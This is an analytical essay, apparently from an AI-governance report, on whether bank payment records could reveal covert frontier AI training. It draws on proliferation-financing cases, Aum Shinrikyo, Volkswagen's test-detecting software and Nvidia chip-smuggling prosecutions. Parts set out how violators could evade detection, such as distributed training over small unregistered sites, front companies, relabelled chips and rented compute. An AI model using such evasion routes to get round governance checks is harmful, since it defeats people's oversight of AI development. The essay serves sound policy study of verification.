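Money launderers try to make the proceeds of crime look legitimate, but proliferation financing can use legitimate money, such as a state's tax revenue or a trading company's profits, to buy missile parts. A bank that wants to stop proliferation financing has to ask where the money is going and how the goods will be used.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, defines proliferation financing in *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025). The definition covers weapons and related materials, including dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. One of FATF's cases shows how hard it can be to tell those uses apart. In 2020, Indian customs officers seized a ship bound for Pakistan whose papers misdescribed a cargo of autoclaves, heated pressure vessels that can be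 used to make missile motors. Aircraft factories also use autoclaves to harden lightweight parts. The officers tied the cargo to Pakistan's missile programme through the bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the goods, which gave evidence of a link between the importer and a missile developer.

A bank would rarely have had that document, because sellers ship most goods on open account. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, acknowledges that bank staff also often lack the specialist knowledge to recognise dual-use goods. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, says in *How Does Global Trade and Receivables Finance Mitigate against Proliferation Financing?* that banks have too little information and expertise to identify proliferation risk in a single transaction. ICC's *Financial crime risk controls* (2023) cites British guidance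 that dual-use goods meant for weapons are hard to identify, even with detailed information. *Combating proliferation financing*, written from a European banking perspective, argues that financial measures can play only a limited role beside export controls.

Banks would have to pay for any new duty to check goods, so they have a motive to call the task hopeless. FATF has no such motive and largely agrees with them, writing that without robust information sharing, private firms may struggle to detect complex schemes through their standard checks.

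Under the international standard, banks have an easier task than finding bad purposes behind clean money. FATF's formal rules define proliferation financing risk "strictly and only" as the breach or evasion of sanctions against named targets, so a bank mainly has to find out whether a listed person or company is behind a payment. Even at this, FATF rated only 16 percent of the countries it had assessed by April 2025 as highly or substantially effective.

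US reports suggest that banks find it harder to identify suspicious payments by the goods involved than by the country. In 2022, FinCEN and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau asked banks to report signs that customers were evading export controls on Russia and Belarus, and in 2023 they made the same request for the whole world. Banks have filed more reports in response to the Russia and Belarus request. FATF attributes this to the broader restrictions on those two countries, which make the payments easier for banks to recognise from the information they receive.

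Financial tracing has also had successes. In 2017, Canadian police told FINTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit, that they suspected an electronics company of shipping controlled circuits abroad. FINTRAC found bank reports on the company that described transfers from people and firms with Russian addresses. Some payments came from a different country than the one where the sender claimed to be, and others came through countries that smugglers might use as stopping points. The police said that FINTRAC's information gave them new suspects and set off a new investigation, and it helped prosecutors in a partner country to seek indictments.

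The case shows that payment records can reveal people the police have missed. But the police supplied the first suspicion, and the warning signs concerned senders and routes. FATF describes a similar French case, in which two companies bought American electronic components that ended up with a sanctioned Russian firm. Banks reported the companies after the French financial intelligence unit circulated the owner's name. FATF places Russian cases like this one outside its formal definition of proliferation risk, because the UN has no proliferation sanctions on Russia. It adds that effective investigations and prosecutions remain rare.

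### Fourteen warning signs about Iran

FinCEN's (2026) May alert on Iran's Revolutionary Guards lists 14 warning signs for banks. The table sorts them by what the customer appears to conceal, although a few would fit in more than one row.

| What the sign concerns | Signs | Example | Would Ostrey set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden party or a hidden link to Iran | 8 | A trading company with opaque ownership in a free trade zone | No |
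| The hidden origin of goods or money | 3 | Oil labelled "Malaysian blend" on a ship with gaps in its tracking record | No |
| An odd way of paying | 3 | Transfers through several exchange houses, which add fees for no commercial reason | No |
| What the buyer will do with the goods | 0 | None | Not applicable |

The alert deals mostly with oil money, which partly explains the empty row. FinCEN's separate June 2025 advisory also covers weapons procurement, and FinCEN says the warning signs in it still apply. The May alert mentions purpose once, where it lists large payments to trading companies "with no clear business purpose" as a sign of a front company. A bank analyst can spot those payments because no visible trade explains them, but a payment for servers has a visible trade behind it.

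This kind of work finds many hidden parties. FinCEN reports that likely shell companies with signs of Iranian links moved about $5 billion in 2024. It identified them from features such as recent registration, little or no internet presence, and addresses or trading partners shared with sanctioned Iranian companies. A state that bought chips through such companies would run a considerable risk of being found. Ostrey, however, has been in business for years under its own name and does not share an address with anyone on a sanctions list.

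### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement that Shoko Asahara built from a yoga school in the 1980s. The Tokyo government registered it as a religious corporation in 1989. It had roughly 10,000 members in Japan, who gave it savings and property. It also ran businesses, including shops that assembled and sold cheap personal computers. US Senate investigators later put its assets at more than $1 billion. Some members gave under pressure, so not all of the money was clean, but the cult had a large income it could explain.

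Asahara's chemists first made sarin, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes, in late 1993 at a compound in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. They then began building a plant meant to produce 70 tonnes. They bought tonnes of industrial chemicals, such as phosphorus trichloride, which manufacturers also use to make pesticides and flame retardants. Much of the buying went through small companies that cult members controlled, including Hasegawa Chemical. Aum therefore hid both the buyer and the purpose from its suppliers, which puts it somewhere between Ostrey and Lindmar.

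To a bank, Aum's purchases looked like a chemical company paying chemical wholesalers. A bank that became suspicious would have had no duty to report them, because the suspicious transaction reports Japan introduced in 1992 covered only drug money at the time. Japanese law did not specifically ban making sarin until after the cult had used it on the Tokyo subway. Aum is therefore weak evidence about what banks can detect, because nobody had asked them to look for this kind of activity.

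Other people noticed quite a lot before 1995. In September 1993, Asahara flew to Perth with about two dozen followers and a supply of chemicals, some in containers labelled hand soap. An Australian court fined two of them for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft. The group went on to a remote sheep station the cult had bought, where Australian police later found traces of sarin. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring hundreds. The police at first suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home. In July, people living near the compound complained of foul fumes, and soil samples from the area contained a substance left when sarin breaks down. The national newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the soil finding on 1 January 1995.

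Meanwhile, detectives investigating the Matsumoto attack had begun to trace who was buying the ingredients of sarin, and the trail led to the cult's companies. Financial intelligence deserves part of the credit, since purchase records pointed to the culprit. But those records came from the chemical sellers, who record what they sell, and the detectives knew which chemicals to ask about only because sarin had already killed people. The police were preparing to raid the compound when cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

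### Volkswagen

Volkswagen did not need front companies to cheat on emissions tests. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen eventually acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

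Volkswagen had sales of about €202 billion in 2014 and spent some €13 billion on research and development. Like other carmakers, it bought engine control units from the German supplier Bosch. A payment for engine software looks the same whether or not the software cheats, so bankers had no reason to investigate. Investors, who had good reason to look for hidden problems, also missed the cheating. When US authorities announced the violation in September 2015, Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days. This is only indirect evidence about bank records, because investors see a company's accounts but not its individual payments.

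Engineers found the cheating by measuring exhaust. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean under the stricter American rules, so it commissioned West Virginia University to test some on the road. The engineers put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. All three passed in a California laboratory. The result was hard to dismiss because the same cars were tested in both settings, and the BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit in both.

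The university published its results in May 2014. For over a year, Volkswagen gave regulators technical explanations and offered a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after they threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. These regulators had specialist engineers and test results that contradicted the company. Ostrey's bank has neither, and it can close its alert after a single reasonable explanation.

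In one respect, Volkswagen was easier to catch than Ostrey would be. It sold its cars to the public, so anyone with the right instruments could drive one and measure its emissions. Ostrey's servers are in a locked building, and the forbidden work ends after twelve days.

### How far the cases support a rule

Three cases are too few to establish that banks do not detect a bad purpose when the payer and the money look ordinary, though they seem to point that way. Banks missed the hijackers, Aum and Volkswagen. If these were a random sample of such schemes and banks had looked for all three, a 63 percent detection rate would still produce three misses in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05. The three failures therefore cannot rule out a detection rate that high, which regulators would welcome.

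The cases are also not a random sample. They are famous because the schemes went a long way before anyone stopped them. If a bank's report had led the police to a sarin laboratory before anyone had made sarin, the case might have ended in a short trial for a lesser offence, or in a secret file. SARs are confidential, and Roth and colleagues note that the public almost never sees investigators use financial records to find terrorists. Leaving out such successes makes banks look worse than they are. The sample also leaves out schemes that nobody ever discovered, all of which banks missed, and this makes banks look better. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

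The work on the hijackers' accounts is stronger evidence than the count because it does not depend on how often banks fail. The commission's staff reread the records with full knowledge of the crime and found nothing that warranted a report. By then, the largest banks had spent two years looking for a profile without finding one. More diligent bank staff would have had the same information. For weapons parts, descriptions by banks and FATF of what a payment contains support a similar conclusion, although nobody has published an equally thorough search of the records. For Aum and Volkswagen, the public record contains too little to say what a determined analyst could have found.

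The cases are also a poor guide to how easily other methods would expose a hidden purpose. Sarin killed people and contaminated soil, and the cars polluted public roads. Schemes with such effects are more likely to be discovered, so they are overrepresented among famous cases. A training run causes no deaths or fumes while it is under way, and the main signs outside the building are electricity use and heat, which Ostrey's permitted work also produces.

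## Whether banks could usefully flag purchases of AI hardware

Banks would not have to judge the purpose of a purchase if a law required them to report every large payment for AI hardware. A specialist agency could then decide which buyers to investigate. US banks already report every cash transaction above $10,000, about 20 million a year, whether or not they suspect wrongdoing. Canadian banks do the same for international transfers of C$10,000 or more.

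This is the best case for financial intelligence, and it avoids most of the difficulties described so far. Ostrey, the invented software company, satisfied its bank with one reasonable explanation, but under an automatic rule the bank would have to report the payment anyway. A payment of $312.5 million is also too big to overlook. Wasil and colleagues want verification methods to give early and reliable warning, where "early" means before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Ostrey pays for its servers months before it trains anything, so the agency would know about the cluster well before the offence. The reliability of the warning would depend on how many other companies trigger the same report.

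### What the bank would have to recognise

Wasil and colleagues' scheme starts with flagging large purchases of AI hardware, which requires a bank to know what a payment is for. Dell also sells laptops and ordinary servers, and the payment message usually doesn't show which the customer bought. A law could fix this by requiring payers to add a code for AI hardware. India already requires a purpose code on cross-border payments. A dishonest buyer could choose the wrong code, but Ostrey would have no reason to, because it doesn't mind people knowing that it bought servers.

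Banks that watched payments to chip makers would mostly see middlemen. Nvidia sells largely to server makers, distributors and system builders, who sell on to the companies that use the chips. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, two of these direct customers accounted for 39 percent of its revenue. Ostrey would pay the server maker, whose payments to Nvidia would combine many customers' orders. Banks would have to watch payments to server makers and resellers instead, which is possible but would require a much longer list of names.

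Customs records describe goods, which bank records don't, so each could be used to check the other. But the importer on the customs form is often the server maker, and if the servers were assembled in the buyer's country, there may be no import of finished machines. Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs data mainly to spot a surge of AI chips into a region, far beyond what its declared facilities need. This could expose a country that is stockpiling chips, but would reveal little about one company in a country that imports hundreds of thousands of them. Wasil and colleagues also note that a violator could make chips locally or use older ones.

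### The case from distributed training

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the most confident published claim in this field for the usefulness of financial intelligence. The claim concerns a developer who avoids owning a large cluster by training one model across many small sites.

Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates constantly, over connections thousands of times faster than home internet. DiLoCo, a family of methods that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and then the sites combine their updates in compressed form. Rahman simulated a developer who does this over 100-megabit internet connections, with no more than 16 H100-equivalents at any site and up to 740 days to finish.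 Every site would be too small to require registration under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

In the simulation, such a developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP with two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, and 10²⁵ FLOP with 34 sites and $31 million. Matching the training run of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, would take 625 sites and about $441 million. He bases his view that financial intelligence is "very well-suited" to the job on this last figure. He writes that purchases of that size are "easily detectable when done by private entities in market economies".

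The $441 million covers only hardware. It is the price of 31,250 Nvidia A100 chips at $7,000 each, roughly doubled to allow for servers and networking. Electricity, rent and staff at 625 sites would add to the payment trail, which helps the argument. The estimate is uncertain because Rahman had to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. The largest published run using these methods took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the Llama run.

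His claim assumes that the buyer is private and operates in a market economy, where an investigator can get at invoices and accounts. It also assumes that the law requires owners to declare their hardware, since otherwise no purchase would count as undisclosed. Finally, it assumes that the regulator already suspects somebody, since he proposes that it "audit organizations suspected of making undisclosed compute-related purchases". He rates the effectiveness of six countermeasures, including whistleblower programmes, chip registries and short-notice inspections, but does not rate financial intelligence. He also concedes that no conventional intelligence tool would by itself defeat a determined state.

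Rahman compares the method to the way banks catch structuring, where a customer splits a large sum of cash into small deposits to avoid a report. The comparison is good for a reason he doesn't spell out. In the United States, structuring is a crime even if the cash is clean, so investigators don't have to find out what the customer meant to do with the money. A ban on splitting up chip purchases to escape registration would give investigators the same advantage.

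Banks might be quite good at finding this kind of splitting. Each of the 625 sites would cost about $700,000, an unremarkable sum for a business, but one source would probably be paying for all of them. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) describes how older bank software flags transactions that match known warning signs, while researchers now model the links between accounts to find patterns that this software misses. These models could plausibly connect several hundred small buyers to one funder.

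It would find no such network around Ostrey, which buys one cluster, with its own money, for one building. A developer that scatters its chips therefore leaves far more for a financial investigator to find than one that buys them openly. The two projects own almost the same computing capacity, since Rahman's developer has 625 sites with just under 16 H100-equivalents each, or about 9,850 in total. But the simulator estimates that the developer's network is only around 15 percent efficient, so it wastes most of that capacity. Ostrey's chips sit together, so it could match the Llama run in about 44 days, on machines that its bank, its supplier and the regulator all know about.

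### How much one flag can tell

When a sign appears, an analyst updates the odds that a company is an offender by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears among offenders than among innocent parties.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 companies buy a large cluster each year and 2 of them are planning covert training. If banks report every large purchase, they are as likely to report an ordinary buyer as a covert one, so a report has a likelihood ratio of 1 among these buyers. The chance that any given one of the agency's 2,000 files belongs to a covert buyer is 2 in 2,000, or 0.1 percent, the same as it was without the reports.

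Suppose the agency finds a sign that 40 percent of covert buyers show and 2 percent of honest buyers show, making it 20 times more common among covert buyers. On average, about 40 of the 1,998 honest buyers and 0.8 of the 2 covert buyers would show it. The chance that a company with the sign is covert would be 0.8 in 40.8, or about 2 percent. That is a big improvement, but about 49 out of 50 flagged companies would still be innocent, and on average 60 percent of covert buyers would not be flagged. For a flagged company to be as likely guilty as not, the sign would have to be about 1,000 times more common among covert buyers than among honest ones.

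Several signs together could make a flag useful if they were independent. Two signs with a likelihood ratio of 20 each would raise the chance to about 29 percent, and three would raise it to 89 percent. But signs from the same bank account are seldom independent. When Ostrey buys its cluster, its bank sees a record payment, possibly a new payee and perhaps a new loan, all from one order. An honest logistics company that placed the same order would produce the same signs.

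The ratio of 20 in the example is a generous guess. Nobody knows whether a sign with a ratio that high exists, because measuring it would require comparing proven covert buyers with honest ones, and there are no proven covert buyers to study.

A defender of the flag can fairly reply that the calculation should start earlier, with all companies. The United States has roughly 6 million companies with employees. If the 2 covert ones are among them, the chance that any one company is covert is 1 in 3 million, and a report of a large purchase raises it to 1 in 1,000. The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3,000, which is excellent. Such reports would cut the search from 6 million companies to 2,000, and an agency with enough inspectors could visit all of those.

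How practical these visits are depends on who carries them out. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need 111 years to visit 2,000 companies, but a little over two years to visit the 41 or so that show the sign. A national regulator faces no such quota, and 2,000 visits a year is modest by the standards of food or workplace inspection. However, detection would then depend on the visits rather than the bank reports.

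### The real numbers

The number of companies that buy large clusters is not public, and the nearest figures are for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of large data centres that also covers smaller ones, down to 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for 100 H100-equivalents. The table uses the estimate's counts in place of the number of buyers and still assumes that 2 buyers are covert.

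| Smallest cluster that triggers a report | Price of the chips | Data centres at least that large | Chance that a reported buyer is covert | Chance after a sign with a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | $312.5 million | 335 to 1,325 | 0.15 to 0.6 percent | 3 to 11 percent |
| 100 H100-equivalents | $3.1 million | 10,000 to 30,000 | 0.007 to 0.02 percent | 0.1 to 0.4 percent |

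The number of data centres is a crude stand-in for the number of buyers. Many of these data centres hold no AI chips, and some companies own dozens, so there could be far fewer buyers. But the estimate probably missed many corporate and Chinese facilities, and it predates most of the recent building. There could also be more covert buyers at the smaller size, which more people can afford. The gap between the two rows matters more than the exact figures. As training methods improve, developers need less computing for a model of a given ability, so regulators would have to lower the trigger over time, and each reduction would flag more honest buyers.

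Spending on AI has also made enormous purchases ordinary. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend well over $600 billion in 2026. Some of that goes to warehouses, offices and other things unrelated to AI, but at the 2025 rate the four companies together spent the price of Ostrey's cluster about every seven hours. Their ordinary purchases would trigger purchase reports constantly.

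The obvious remedy of exempting well-known companies would leave out the AI hardware purchases of the companies with the most chips and the most people who know how to train a model. The US rule on cash has such an exemption, which lets banks stop reporting the cash transactions of companies listed on the main stock exchanges. That makes sense for cash, because a supermarket chain deposits a lot of it and is unlikely to be laundering drug money. The same exemption for AI hardware would cover Ostrey if it were listed.

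Flagging these purchases would add little paperwork. US financial institutions filed about 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, so another 2,000 would add 0.04 percent. Even if each buyer paid in ten instalments and each instalment produced a report, the total would rise by less than half a percent.

How law enforcement responds to existing reports is a better guide to what new ones might achieve. The most detailed evidence comes from a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks. In 2017, these institutions reviewed around 16 million alerts from their monitoring software and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to any follow-up question from law enforcement. Together, these figures imply that about one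 alert in 600 led to a question.

Banks would like to file fewer reports, so the trade group had reason to publish a low number. The number also misses many uses of the reports, because investigators can search them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank that filed them, and a report nobody needed in 2017 might help in a case two years later. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies and estimated that about 72 percent had used bank-secrecy reports, which include reports on cash, in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

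The two findings are compatible. A single report rarely starts a case, but investigators already working on a case often find something useful in the database. Automatic reports of AI hardware purchases would probably work the same way, but be less useful for starting cases because, unlike ordinary suspicious activity reports, they would not record that someone at the bank thought something was wrong.

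### If the law required every cluster to be registered

All of this assumes that a company is allowed to buy a cluster without telling anyone. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would end that by requiring governments to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

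A purchase report is then much more useful, because the agency can check it against the register. A company that has paid for 10,000 chips and registered none has either made a mistake or broken the law, and the agency can tell this without knowing what the chips are for.

If the 2 covert buyers among the same 2,000 hide their clusters, and 1 percent of the honest ones forget to register, the comparison produces about 22 unregistered purchases. Two of these are covert, so each has a 9 percent chance of being covert. A covert buyer is 100 times as likely as an honest one to be missing from the register, which is a likelihood ratio of 100. The agency can narrow the list further by writing to the unregistered buyers. An honest company that forgot will register and let an inspector count its chips. A covert one must do the same or lie about a building that an inspector can visit.

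| Buyer | Report without a register | Report checked against a register |
|---|---|---|
| Honest company | Looks like every other buyer | Matches its entry |
| Company that hides its cluster | Looks like every other buyer | No entry, which is strong evidence |
| Ostrey, which registers its cluster and misuses it | Looks like every other buyer | Matches its entry |

Registration therefore makes the flag useful for finding hidden clusters, but it would not help detect Ostrey, whose payment, supplier's sales record and registration would all match. A company in its position would be foolish not to register, since registering has no downside for it and a missing entry is the only thing this system reliably catches.

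Whether the register would help catch Rahman's distributed developer depends largely on how it defines a cluster. A site with 50 A100 chips has slightly less computing capacity than 16 H100s, so its owner would not have to register it, and a missing entry would not show a violation. Rahman proposes counting memory as well. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory that training needs, whereas 50 A100s have 4,000. If the law required registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the developer would have to use smaller sites, about five times as many for a model of the same quality, and the cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would rise by about half. Each extra site would add purchases, leases and staff that investigators could find. The agency could also add up everything one payer had bought and compare the total with what that payer had registered.

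Sellers are a better source for this comparison than banks, however, because they know far more about each order. Scher and colleagues list eleven ways to locate existing clusters, and reports from banks are not among them. They rate supply-chain tracking, which relies mainly on sales records from chip and server makers, as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. Data centres also need many other specialised components, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that documents from the suppliers of these components could help reveal hidden data centres.

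Payment records would still be a useful check on sellers, because a distributor that left a sale out of its own records would have trouble removing the payment from the records of its customer's bank. Payment records would also help with second-hand chips. Rahman's developer buys A100s, an older model now mostly sold between owners and resellers, so Nvidia's sales records would not show who has them today.

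Banks could also help in the first months of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments track every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for hidden capacity once, when the agreement takes effect. That search would be for chips that companies bought earlier, when they had no duty to declare them. US banks must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more for five years, so the records held at the end of 2026 would go back to before the first H100 sales in 2022. An agency could ask for all large payments to server makers and resellers over that period and compare the payers with the new register. For each year it delayed, it would lose access to the oldest year of records.

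### Finding a suspect and checking one

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists ways to enforce limits on AI research and training, distinguishes gathering intelligence on known high-risk targets from gathering it to identify unknown ones. The proposals for financial intelligence mostly don't make this distinction, although the likelihood ratio means very different things in the two cases.

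In the search for an unknown suspect, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 raised the chance from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. Suppose instead that an engineer has told the regulator about a secret project at her company, and the regulator thinks her story has a 20 percent chance of being true. Finding the same sign in the company's records would raise that chance to 83 percent. The bank's evidence is the same in both cases, and the result is higher only because the engineer's report raised the starting probability.

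In the terrorism and export cases, payment records worked well for tracing known suspects. Investigators gave banks a name, and the banks found the accounts. Rahman likewise proposes auditing organisations that the regulator already suspects. His method begins with a known developer, although he writes of "uncovering" distributed training, which suggests a search for unknown ones.

Payment records could settle some accusations. If the engineer said that her company had 5,000 chips in an undeclared building, an investigator could look for payments for servers, rent and electricity, and finding all three would leave little doubt. If she worked at Ostrey and said that it was using its registered cluster to train a forbidden model, the investigator would find the same three kinds of payment. But Ostrey would have made them whether or not she was telling the truth, so they would not change the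 20 percent chance that her claim was true.

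## Which covert developers financial checks would miss

Ostrey is hard for a bank to catch because it hides only what its chips do. Other covert developers would have more to hide, and bank records might expose many of them. Nobody has publicly identified a covert training project, so a list of likely developers has to draw on related crimes, such as chip smuggling, and on what each developer would need to obtain. An analyst can sort these developers by whether they would have to hide the money's origin, the owner, the purpose, or several of these.

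### Front companies buying for a barred party

Front companies that buy AI chips usually do so to get round export rules, which require more attention to purpose than banking rules do. According to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing, US licence requirements depend on the destination of the goods, the end user and the end use. However, exporters learn the end use mostly from the buyer.

In the case that US prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, the buyer lied. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the H100 price used for Ostrey's cluster, that sum would buy about 5,000 chips, half the number Ostrey wants. Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in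 October 2025.

Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. That is less than a third of the value of the chips, and the department does not explain in its announcement how the group paid for the rest.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Both allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. These were accusations when the department announced them, and Hsu's guilty plea does not prove them. According to the complaint against Gong, straw purchasers, who buy in their own names for someone else, claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at US warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake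 company called SANDKYAN, and the group allegedly shipped the chips as generic computer parts.

The department did not say in its announcement what first led investigators to the group, and any report a bank made about the wire transfers would be confidential. The transfers helped show who was paying, but most of the evidence the department describes concerns the goods, such as the labels, the shipping papers and a consignment that federal officers detained. Yuan allegedly discussed what story to tell to get that consignment back. Officers seized more than $50 million of chips. Prosecutors did not need to prove what the Chinese customers would do with the chips, because exporting them without a licence was already an offence.

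Payment records mattered more clearly in the case of ALX Solutions, a California company. It told the authorities that it was shipping to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the U.S. Department of Justice found no payments from those companies. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators could see the mismatch because they had both the export records and the business records. ALX's bank would have seen the foreign income but not the names on the export forms. By that January, ALX had been exporting for more than a year, according to the dates in Export Compliance Daily (2025), so it no longer looked like a company set up for a single order.

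In a Florida indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice also alleges that the conspirators received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and lied about where the chips were going. But cases reach court only when something gives the buyer away, so they probably make such obvious payment trails look more common among smugglers than they are.

A larger scheme may have left more consistent records. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, concerns servers worth billions of dollars. KEYT, a California television station, reports that the men allegedly used a pass-through company in Southeast Asia to place the orders. Fox News reports that they and the company's executives allegedly prepared false documents showing the company as the end user. If that company also paid from its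 own account, the payments would have matched the paperwork, and a bank would have had to look beyond both to find the Chinese customers.

Front companies like the fictional Lindmar are still the covert developers that banks are best equipped to find, because banks check ownership, source of funds and sanctions. These companies are most likely to be exposed when two records disagree, such as an export form and a payment. But an intermediary with a long trading history and its own funds could go undetected.

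Financial checks can also miss covert developers after a government relaxes its export controls. Some buyers no longer need a front company and can order chips in their own names, so the financial signs that would have exposed them disappear, even if they still intend to train a forbidden model. The Wire China (2026) points out that officials announced Gatekeeper on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

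### Criminals with illegal money

A criminal group that wanted to train a model would have to hide where its money came from as well as what the money was for. To buy a $312.5 million cluster, it would have to move that much criminal income into the banking system and explain it, and a bank would have many chances to notice.

A gang would have less money to launder if it rented computing power instead of buying it. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $8.4 million at the cloud price assumed earlier, while the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates that victims paid ransomware gangs roughly $1.1 billion in 2023. A gang could launder $8.4 million through an ordinary business over several years. Once the money looks like that business's sales, the gang is in nearly the same position as Ostrey, except that an investigation into the original crime might still lead to the gang.

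Criminals can also steal computing power. Some already take over companies' cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that cloud providers offer tools to detect this. The thieves make no purchase, so the theft is most likely to be discovered through the victim's cloud bill or by the provider's security team. A theft large enough for frontier training would be hard to miss, but a gang might manage a smaller run. Most gangs would probably rather steal a finished model than train one, and few have the skills to do either.

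### Rich individuals and companies outside AI

A billionaire with documented wealth has no need to hide the money, but would have to explain the purchase. A private individual has no everyday use for 10,000 AI chips, so a bank could reasonably ask what they are for. The obvious solution is to start a company. Investors now fund many new firms with few staff and no sales, even though such firms resemble front companies. Safe Superintelligence, an American AI start-up, raised $1 billion in 2024 when it had about ten employees and no product, and it planned to spend much of the money on computing.

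The billionaire's source of wealth and the company's ownership would both pass a bank's checks. Family offices, which manage the money of rich families, are not among the US businesses that must file SARs. The project would be more likely to be discovered through the people it hired, since journalists and competitors watch where AI researchers go. The billionaire could avoid that attention too by quietly paying an existing laboratory to do the work, which the bank would see as an investment.

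An established company like Ostrey has an easier time because it already has staff, offices and a plausible need for computing. Nobody counts how many companies could buy a cluster, but sales figures give an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The 500 largest companies in the world each had sales of about $32 billion or more in *Fortune* magazine's 2025 ranking. If a typical company invests 5 percent of its sales in buildings and equipment each year, it would need sales of $6.25 billion to buy a $312.5 million cluster with one year's investment. Company sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, in which halving the sales threshold doubles the number of companies above it. This implies that about 2,600 companies have sales of at least $6.25 billion.

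Zipf's law predicts that about 2,200 companies worldwide have sales above $7.4 billion. *Fortune*'s US ranking provides a check, because the 500th-largest US company had sales of about that much. Of the global 500, 138 are American. If the US share is the same further down the global ranking, the number is about 1,800, which is close enough for this purpose.

The result depends on how much of its investment a company would risk and whether it buys or rents.

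| How the company pays | Sales it needs | Companies, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the cluster with a tenth of one year's investment | $62.5 billion | 250 |
| Buys the cluster with a full year's investment | $6.25 billion | 2,600 |
| Buys the cluster with two years' investment or a loan, like Ostrey | $3 billion | 5,000 |
| Rents computing for one run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a full year's investment | $170 million | 100,000 |

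The last row extrapolates the pattern a long way and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Spreading the work over many small sites would make little difference, since about 1,800 companies each invest enough in a year to cover even the $441 million of hardware in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

Covert training takes skilled researchers as well as money, and far fewer companies could assemble the researchers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at tens of thousands, most of whom presumably work for companies that are already well known. He also expects most companies to obey a ban. He informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Many more companies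 could therefore pay for covert training than are likely to attempt it, and a bank has no way to tell which companies are the likely offenders.

### A trading fund that became an AI laboratory

High-Flyer, the Chinese fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, is a relevant example because it bought thousands of advanced chips for one plausible purpose and later turned to training frontier models. It was not a covert developer, since it discussed its computing publicly and there was no limit on training for it to break.

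Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund High-Flyer in Hangzhou in the mid-2010s. It trades shares using computer models, and in 2016 it began using models built with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Training them takes the same kind of chips as training a language model. The fund's first large cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, had about 1,100 chips and cost about 200 million yuan. In 2021, the fund started work on Fire-Flyer 2, with a budget of 1 billion yuan, or about $155 million.

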